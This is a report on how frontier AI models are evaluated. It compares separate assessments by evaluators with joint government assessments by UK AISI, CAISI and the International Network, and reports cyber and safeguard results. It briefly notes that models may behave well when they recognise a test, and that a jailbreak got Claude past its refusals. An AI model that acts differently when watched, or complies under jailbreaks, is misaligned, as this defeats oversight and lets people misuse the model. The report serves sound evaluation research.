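# Separate evaluators or one joint government assessment of frontier AI models

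## Who tests frontier models, and what can be pooled

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that build these models test them before release, and outside bodies also test many of them. Both look mainly for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making chemical and biological weapons, and for behaviour that people could not reliably control. The outside evaluators are government institutes, nonprofits, contractors and university teams, and nobody has settled how they should divide the work. Each can run its own tests and reach its own conclusions, or several can carry out a joint assessment and publish one finding.

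### What an evaluation consists of

Evaluators usually begin with one of three questions. Can the model do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's server? Would it do something its developer does not want, such as lying to a user or taking on work nobody assigned? If it has a dangerous ability, do its safeguards (refusals and filters) keep the public from using it? NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes evaluators who assess a company's safety procedures as a whole, which is closer to an audit than a model test.

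For the same model, the answer to one of these questions can be reassuring and the answer to another worrying. A developer may reasonably release a model with a dangerous ability if the safeguards are good enough. The "would it" question is probably the hardest to answer by testing, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

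Evaluators have to get a model to show what it can do, a process they call elicitation. A model that fails a task when given a simple request may succeed with better instructions, more computing time or a set of tools. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the methods of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its staff rewrite prompts, adjust how varied the model's answers are, train the model further on the subject of the test, try to break its safeguards, and build software that lets it use the internet or manage files. They also ask developers for a "helpful only" version, which complies with requests that the public version would refuse, since a refusal tells an evaluator little about the underlying ability. Even so, the institute wrote that it was still a long way from being able to claim it had matched the most a well-motivated attacker could get out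 of a model.

A test harness is software that runs a model through the tasks, gives it tools and records the results. UK AISI wrote one, Inspect AI, and made it open source so that other evaluators could use it. Many of the institute's cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the harness gives the model access to a target computer and the model has to break in and find a hidden string of text.

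Such a task is easy to score, because the model either found the flag or did not. Open-ended questions are harder. At UK AISI, domain experts write a rubric for each question, a second language model grades the answers against it, and staff check the grader's marks against those of human experts. Evaluators also need a baseline, meaning the score of people or of other models on the same tasks. A model that solves 40% of a set of tasks is well ahead of novices if they solve 5%, but behind them if they solve 60%.

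The last step is to judge from the scores how dangerous a model would be in the real world. UK AISI tries to do this with risk models, which set out how a given ability could lead to a given harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for example, the prompts should look like those an inexperienced person would write. The institute also found that models' performance varied a lot across different kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence about the rest. In 2024 it thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a model as safe. That caution still seems justified. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, told NPR in September 2026 that it is still very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the settings of the test.

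An evaluation can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose an evaluator builds a practice network to test whether a model can break into a small company's network without human help. If the model could do it in three hours but the evaluator stops every run after one, the evaluator misses the danger. A false alarm can occur if the model cannot break into unfamiliar networks, but the evaluator spent a week improving the prompts on the same practice network used for the final score. The model then succeeds because the prompts have come to contain the solution. UK AISI guards against this second error by keeping the tasks used for elicitation separate from those used for the final score.

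The score alone does not reveal either error. Zero successes in twenty runs could mean that the model is incapable or that the time limit was too short.

Time pressure makes misses more likely. To cope with short testing windows, UK AISI described a three-tier scheme, which in 2024 was still an ideal it was working towards. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another one to two weeks on elicitation by hand and some red teaming, in which experts probe the model and try to get it to do harm. Only a large jump in ability or a worrying result at that stage leads to the deepest work, which can take several weeks and include trials of how much the model helps real people. If the light tests miss a problem, nobody starts the heavier ones. The institute listed this as an open question.

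### The evaluators at work in late 2026

UK AISI is a government body that has tested models since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. It studies cyber, chemical and biological misuse, whether AI agents can act in ways that limit human oversight, how models affect people and society, and how well safeguards withstand attack.

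Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MeriTalk, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the centre's latest assessment under CAISI,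 which remains the most convenient name for a body whose work spans all three.

CAISI leads the US government's unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Testing before release is voluntary in both countries. CAISI works through agreements with developers, and by May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It announced the other three on 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.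 By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Meta was the obvious absence, and in late June the White House was still pressing it to submit its models (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026). That month the administration said it would ask developers to hand over their most advanced models up to 30 days before public release (Reuters, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers*, 2026). It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders had little way of knowing what a developer agrees to when it takes part.

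Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. In 2026 the Network finished its first guidance document, which covers how evaluators should define their objectives, choose benchmarks, elicit abilities and make their results comparable.

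Independent research organisations, mostly nonprofits, also test frontier models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for signs of scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from the people in charge of it. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, and Palisade Research studies AI capabilities, including hacking. Several organisations of this kind have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluations and asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

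Contractors do some of the testing work for governments and developers. Scale AI, which builds testing infrastructure, writes tests with CAISI. The consulting firm Accenture is to embed evaluators at Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees.

University groups and academic red teams make up the rest. They mostly study public models, often by attacking the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products, so the government institutes and a handful of nonprofits are unusual in having greater access.

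### Six parts of the work

Joint testing can be partial, because evaluators can pool or keep separate at least six parts of an evaluation: access to the model, staff, tools, tests, analysis and the verdict.

Access covers which version of the model an evaluator gets, for how long and on what terms. Separate evaluators each negotiate their own access. SecureBio, for example, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release and cut back its plans to fit, but got four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. With pooled access, one body makes the agreement and others test under it. CAISI already does some of this within the US government, since experts from other agencies may take part in its evaluations.

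Those visiting experts are also an example of pooled staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for private auditors, who could form consortia or subcontract when no single organisation has all the expertise needed.

Evaluators can pool tools without meaning to. If two teams both run their tasks on Inspect, they share a harness, and a bug in it could affect both teams.

Evaluators have good reasons to guard their tests, meaning the tasks and questions themselves. Developers may train models on any test that circulates widely, and questions about chemical or biological weapons can themselves be hazardous. In a piece for the International Network, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods while withholding sensitive datasets of this kind. Evaluators can therefore share a test's description or scoring criteria and keep the questions private.

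Analysis turns raw results into a claim. It involves deciding which runs to discard as faulty, how to grade a half-finished attack, and whether a failure reflects the model or the set-up. Two teams can analyze the same transcripts separately, and they may well disagree.

The verdict is the finding that evaluators publish or give to a government. Evaluators can issue separate verdicts even when they have shared everything up to that point, or agree on one verdict after separate analyses.

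A joint project can pool staff and tests but leave the final judgment to one partner. Scale AI and CAISI together developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful ends, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government chose chemistry as the subject, Scale contributed expertise in building tests, and the two kept the questions private. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on it, but Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government has to analyze the results and make the decisions that follow.

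Three simple designs are useful as reference points:

| Part of the work | Everything joint | Everything separate | Shared access, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | One agreement, one testing window | Each evaluator negotiates its own | One agreement, one testing window |
| Staff | One combined team | Own staff | Own staff |
| Tools | One harness | Own harness | Own harness |
| Tests | One set | Own set | Own set |
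| Analysis | Done together | Own analysis | Own analysis |
| Verdict | One finding | Several findings | Several findings |

Real arrangements rarely fit one column exactly. Governments have moved towards the first with the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Nonprofits that make their own deals with developers are closer to the second, though any that use Inspect have pooled a tool. In the third, evaluators who share a testing window might compare findings halfway through, and their tests would then no longer be fully separate.

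Pooling saves scarce resources, above all skilled staff and days with an unreleased model, and gives a government one finding to act on. But a mistake in a pooled part reaches everyone who relies on that part. Separate evaluators may catch what others missed, but they repeat much of the same effort on the same model and can leave decision-makers with conflicting findings. The chance of catching something depends on how differently the evaluators work, and the saving from pooling depends on which parts they pool. In 2024, UK AISI saw great value in many parties tackling the problem from different angles, but it also chose its own subjects partly to avoid duplicating others' work.

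## How a joint government test is run

Governments have used the word "joint" for different arrangements. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested the same two models, each with its own tasks, and presented both sets of results in one report per model. The International Network has run three exercises in which members divided the translation, testing and analysis among themselves, mainly to learn how to test rather than to judge a model. In July 2026 the American and British institutes published a single assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A full joint test needs an agreement with the developer, a period of access, a division of the work, test runs, checking and a report. The projects described here shared different steps, and their organisers disclosed very different amounts about who did what.

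### The US–UK tests of 2024

In the autumn of 2024, soon after signing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, later CAISI), Anthropic and OpenAI each let US AISI and UK AISI test a model before release. Anthropic's was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's was o1, released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their access to Claude as "a limited period" without giving the number of days. The institutes shared their findings with each developer before the release, then published them four weeks after Claude's release and about two weeks after o1's.

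The o1 test used an early version of the model that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and UK AISI wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber ability.

The institutes did not divide the subjects between them. Both worked on biology, cyber and software development for each model, and on safeguards for Claude as well, but each brought its own tasks. For Claude the work looked like this:

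| Subject | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five sets of multiple-choice research questions from the public LAB-Bench | Did not publish its findings |
| Cyber | 40 public hacking challenges (Cybench) | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | 9 tasks in which the model improves a machine-learning system | 14 families of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR's |
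| Safeguards | Harmful requests from the public HarmBench | HarmBench requests and three other sets, one of them private |

The two institutes' methods were more alike than their tasks. Staff at both used practice tasks to fix their set-ups before running the full set, and both used the same basic agent design. Software sends the model a task and a list of tools, runs the command the model replies with on an isolated computer, returns the output, and repeats this until the model finishes or runs out of steps. US AISI moved its cyber challenges onto Inspect, the British testing framework. Both institutes also compared the new model with the same older ones to give its scores a point of reference.

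In the cyber tests, each institute gave the model ten attempts at a challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Claude solved 13 of US AISI's 40 challenges (32.5%), and the best older model solved 14 (35%). Of the 14 challenges that UK AISI rated "apprentice" level, meaning someone with one to three years in the job, Claude solved 5 (36%) and the best older model solved 4 (29%). Each gap is a single challenge, and both results are what one would expect from a model roughly as good at hacking as its predecessors.

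The gap was wider for o1. US AISI found that o1 solved 45% of its challenges, 10 points more than the best older model. These included three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. O1 solved one of the three in all ten attempts, and the fastest human team had taken 42 minutes on it. UK AISI found o1 slightly behind Claude on both its easier and its apprentice-level challenges, though within the margin of error. An evaluator would have reported some progress using only the American tasks but none using only the British ones. This seems to me a fairly good argument for keeping two sets of tests even when institutes cooperate, although 10 points on the American set is only four challenges and the standard error on each score was about 8 points.

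The o1 report also gives a rough idea of how much a score can change when the same evaluator tests the same model twice. Claude solved 32.5% of US AISI's challenges in November and 35% in December, when it served as a comparison model. UK AISI's figure for Claude at apprentice level rose from 36% to 46%, though one challenge had been removed from the set between the two tests. A gap of that size between two institutes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree.

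Results in software development depended even more on the choice of task. US AISI scored Claude by how far it improved a machine-learning system, from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result, and Claude averaged 57%. UK AISI used two machine-learning tasks that take an expert one to six hours and counted any score of 80% or below as a failure, and Claude succeeded 5% of the time. Both numbers can be right, but a policymaker who saw only the first would have a very different idea of whether Claude could help build other models than one who saw only the second.

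In the Claude test neither institute reported rerunning the other's biology, cyber or software tasks. The nearest they came to a cross-check was on safeguards. Both took harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, and US AISI borrowed a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) that UK AISI had written against the previous Claude. Each then graded the answers in its own way:

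- UK AISI had a language model mark each answer as compliant or not. Under this jailbreak Claude complied 78% of the time, and it complied with 98% of the requests at least once in five tries.
- US AISI had a language model score each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Under the same jailbreak at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5, while 98% scored 1 when US AISI used no jailbreak at all.

In a trial, US AISI's grader matched the staff's score exactly on only 32 of 50 answers, and was within one point on 47. Still, two graders the institutes had built separately both found that the jailbreak worked, so the finding probably does not depend on a quirk of either. The check could not find weaknesses that neither team had thought to attack.

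The institutes then published everything in one report but gave no joint verdict. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and accurately described the testing as parallel. Each chapter of the report names the institute that did the work, and the introduction warns against taking the results as a sign that the model is safe or fit for release.

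A joint report can still mislead. UK AISI withheld its biology findings for both models, so the biology chapters contain only the American results, and readers cannot tell whether the British findings were more or less worrying. US AISI found Claude well below human experts on most of its question sets, but slightly better than them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. It noted that it had tested practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. The o1 report also contradicts itself on a headline cyber result. Its summary puts both o1 and Claude at 46% at apprentice level, while the detailed chapter puts o1 at 36%. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* uses the lower figure.

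The developers treated the government tests as one source among several. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions both the joint test and a separate assessment with METR. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) acknowledges the institutes' work in one sentence but does not give the results.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government that wanted to warn people beforehand had little time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July, a week after the release, and covers only cyber capabilities. The two institutes ran a selection of their tests, which they attribute to how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they mention no agreement with Moonshot.

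They used two main tests. One, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn a given flaw into a working attack, and the benchmark records how far it gets, from reproducing the crash to reading and writing memory it should not reach, taking control of the program, and finally running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any task, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

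The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six and seven times.

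The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They pointed out that the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path its designers put there on purpose. All of this makes the test easier than a real attack. But the institutes had only a week, which by UK AISI's account of its methods is about enough for automated tests with some checking, and they did not describe how much effort they put into elicitation. Kimi K3's scores are probably better read as a lower bound on its abilities.

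Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the attempts are independent, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The evidence that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models is much stronger, because zero successes compared with 20 out of 41 is hard to explain by luck.

The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines many tests. They used a method from exam statistics that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures, so models can share a scale even if they did not all take the same tasks. A rise of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would take a model from a 50% chance to about 91%. The institutes used results from several kinds of cyber task for other models but only ExploitBench for Kimi K3, so its position has a wider confidence interval. Even that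 interval may understate the uncertainty about its general cyber ability, since tests on 41 browser flaws are a poor measure of how well a model moves through a network or writes malware.

The institutes attribute every run to "UK AISI / CAISI" without saying which of them did the work, although in 2024 they named the institute behind every test. One may have run ExploitBench and the other the simulated network, or both may have run both. The charts are credited to CAISI and NIST, but that identifies at most who drew them. The weight the finding deserves depends partly on who ran the tests. If both institutes ran them and got similar numbers, the assessment includes a replication. If they split the tests, each number comes from one team, and the other institute contributed a review at most.

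### The Network's three exercises

The International Network set out to study the testing itself. Its members announced the first exercise in San Francisco in November 2024, the second in Paris in February 2025 and the third around a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of each institute's role, based on the published reports.

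In the first exercise, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one benchmark in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave advice, but the pilot report names only the three institutes that led it.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a larger group in the second exercise, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The group tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages through two open-weight models and had a language model grade the answers, and members checked the grades in their own languages.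 The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and the rate reached 15% for Telugu and 18.9% for Japanese. In Kiswahili, reviewers found that models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

Nine members took part in the third exercise, which tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led the one on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and the UK led the one on hacking.

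The hacking strand was the more careful experiment. The UK, Australia and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) were the three members that ran it. All three started from the same settings on the same two benchmarks, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed different settings. A shared starting point matters because otherwise nobody could say whether a difference in scores came from the setting or from the team. They found that:

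- One model's accuracy fell as they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, while the other model hardly changed.
- Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.
- On between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, they had run into bugs in the simulated computers. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, but some of these failures may have been the evaluators' fault.

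The second finding may not generalize. The institutes acknowledged that a limit that makes no difference to a weak model, which gives up or repeats itself, could hold back a strong one. On the much longer simulated network in 2026, UK AISI and CAISI allowed Kimi K3 forty times as many tokens.

Two language models served as judges in the fraud and leakage strand, and they disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases. For most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, so an evaluator who relied on them would tend to report agents as safer than they were. Agents passed about 40% of the tests in English and slightly fewer overall in other languages, but a gap of a few points is unreliable if the grader misjudges one case in four.

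The Network's 2026 guidance document covers some of the same problems. Adan and colleagues found no fourth published exercise up to October 2026.

### How much a junior partner decides

Kenya's AI Safety Institute checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise. It took on more in the third, when it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and tools for them, and helped to analyse the hacking transcripts. Among the members that did not lead a strand, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Adan and colleagues still rate Kenya's independence in the third exercise as minimal.

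They separate two kinds of control. Design authority is control over what evaluators test and how they score it, and it has a weaker form, in which an institute supplies tasks or languages under rules that others have set. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs. Kenya gained some of the weaker form of design authority and, as far as the public record goes, no infrastructure authority. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, wrote the instructions for human reviewers and led the analysis. In the third exercise as a whole the members divided the work like this:

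| Institute | Main contribution | Ran models? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the fraud and leakage strand | Yes, the main tests |
| United Kingdom | Led the hacking strand | Yes, the main tests |
| France | New tasks, a different prompt for the judge, extra measures | Yes, variations |
| South Korea | Checked the reference annotations, varied settings | Yes, variations |
| Australia | Checked the reference annotations, extra measures | Yes, hacking tests |
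| EU AI Office | Analysed hacking transcripts | Yes, hacking tests |
| Japan | Checked the reference annotations, Japanese translation and analysis | None on record |
| Canada | Farsi translation and analysis, hacking transcripts | None on record |
| Kenya | New fraud tasks, Kiswahili translation and analysis, hacking transcripts | None on record |

Wealth alone does not explain who ran models, since Canada and Japan, like Kenya, did not. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to specialise. Adan and colleagues concede that published documents cannot settle this, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Their measure of independence also partly assumes its conclusion, because it includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so an institute that runs none cannot score well.

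The division also makes some sense. People who speak Kiswahili are scarcer in this field than people who can run a benchmark, and having nine institutes each set up the same test would waste most of the effort. The division becomes a problem when the leaders' instruments are wrong. The automated judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they had no documented way to change the judge and rerun the test, or to publish a rival analysis. A joint exercise can therefore collect local knowledge while one team still controls the scoring.

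Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one family of tasks, including its scoring, get direct access to the models, and have the right to publish separately. This would reduce the efficiency that makes pooling attractive, because someone would have to arrange the access and check each extra set-up. The extra work seems worthwhile for tests in a language that the lead institute's staff do not speak.

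### What pooling achieved and what one finding hides

A single institute could not have done some of this work. Native speakers checked answers in ten languages in the second exercise, and Australia alone drew on five outside research groups. For o1, US AISI brought in experts from the National Security Agency and three other American bodies to help with the cyber and biology tests. Two governments published a joint finding on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights. If they had published separately and disagreed about whether the model was a serious threat or second-rate, companies deciding how urgently to strengthen their defences would have had to work out which government to believe.

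The drawback is that a joint finding conceals how the evaluators reached it. Suppose one institute had found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, and the other step 12, because they had given it different tools. They could have published the higher number, averaged the two, or adjusted the set-up until the results agreed. In each case, readers would see one number and would not learn that the choice of tools had made a difference of five steps. The institutes may have had no such disagreement, but an outsider could not tell from the assessment.

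Even who led an exercise can be unclear. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Japan among the leaders of the Network's third exercise, while UK AISI names only Singapore and the UK. The institutes could easily fix most of these reporting problems by naming whoever ran each test, printing both results where two teams ran the same one, and marking any subject on which a partner has withheld its findings. The 2024 reports did the first and last of these, and the institutes were still able to publish together.

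## What separate evaluators found on the same models

When evaluators publish separately, readers can see differences in their results that a joint finding tends to hide. Open-weight models are the easiest to compare this way because an evaluator doesn't need an agreement with the developer. In 2026, CAISI and UK AISI each tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and published their results separately.

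### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) bases its cyber findings mainly on two tests. On ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws that the two institutes later used on Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 hard hacking challenges on a training platform at Arizona State University, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. CAISI combined these results with those from older cyber tests and concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

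UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, dated 17 July, reports results on the institute's own set of 70 short exercises in areas such as cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The exercises range from 18 that suit a technically minded novice to eight that call for someone with at least ten years in cybersecurity. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as two February models, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels of difficulty.

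Both institutes put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, and they used different tasks. This is stronger evidence than the same test run twice. If Z.ai's training data included solutions to some of the CTF-Archive challenges, which are public, CAISI's score would be too high, and a second team that reran CTF-Archive would get the same inflated score. The rerun would show that CAISI had run the test properly, but it could not reveal the leak. UK AISI's exercises would not share that flaw. For both results to be wrong in the same way, a separate problem would have had to raise GLM-5.2 to the level of the same reference model in UK AISI's tests too, which is possible but less likely than a single leak.

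The agreement is still a bit weaker than it looks. CAISI ran its agent tests on Inspect, the harness that UK AISI wrote. "Similar to Opus 4.6" is also a loose finding, since a somewhat better or worse model could still have Opus 4.6 as its nearest match. And the institutes may have known each other's results. CAISI's report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI can't have finished it before the day of UK AISI's post. Six days later the two institutes published together on Kimi K3. Knowing the other institute's answer would not change how many challenges a model solves, but it could influence which reference model an institute judges closest.

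UK AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times through The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to about step 11 and then stalled, finishing roughly level with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Results on UK AISI's other simulated networks were similar. UK AISI treats these network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

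For GLM-5.2, the estimated lag varied more by the ability tested than by the institute. UK AISI estimated four months for one ability and seven for another. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to a model four months older, and its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI reported no results from a long simulated attack for GLM-5.2, so its work neither supports nor contradicts UK AISI's seven-month figure.

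CAISI disagreed more sharply with the developer, Z.ai, which had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden tests, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

### How CAISI puts models on one scale

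CAISI compares models through item response theory, the method from exam statistics behind the Kimi K3 scale. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher, and an 88% chance when it is two units higher. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit its full table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI then converts the abilities to points, with a 400-point difference again meaning ten times the odds of solving a task.

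In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 (±28). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 (±46), but its margin of error overlaps with DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so the scores don't firmly establish which of the two is better.

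The method can also estimate missing results. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, then used the fitted abilities and difficulties to estimate a score of 32% on the whole set. The estimate is accurate if the model would have done as well on the untested tasks as its other results predict.

The main weakness is that each model gets a single ability score. CAISI uses the simplest version of the method, which assumes that if one model's odds of solving some task are three times another's, its odds are three times as high on every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't fit this assumption well. It was level with Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions (90% against 91%) but far behind on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%). A single score averages such differences, so it depends on how much weight each subject gets.

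CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, and split each subject's weight equally among its tests. Of the nine tests it lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three are in mathematics and one is in abstract reasoning, so ARC-AGI-2 counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together. If CAISI had weighted all nine tests equally, mathematics would have made up a third of the total instead of a fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably have come out closer to the frontier, because it beat Opus 4.6 on all or nearly all of the mathematics. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so it could not have picked tests because DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on them. For GLM-5.2 it also fitted a separate scale for cyber, which seems to me a sensible way to reduce the problem.

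Some differences between evaluators' scores come from how they run a test. Many evaluators use SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real problems from software projects. CAISI notes that its scores on it tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, its token limit and the software it puts around the model. Even on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. It is therefore risky to compare models using scores from different evaluators. Comparing two models within CAISI's table is safer because they faced the same conditions, although a tight token limit may hurt one model more than the other.

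CAISI runs the models on its own servers and checks its set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published scores before trusting its results. It matched the developer's scores on the science questions for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a badly installed model is unlikely to explain a different result on another test. Small choices, such as the prompt, can still affect scores. On the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

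### How far behind is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and the published estimates of its lag behind the best closed models run from two months to eight:

| Source | What it measured | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected itself | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
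| CAISI | Nine tests in five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

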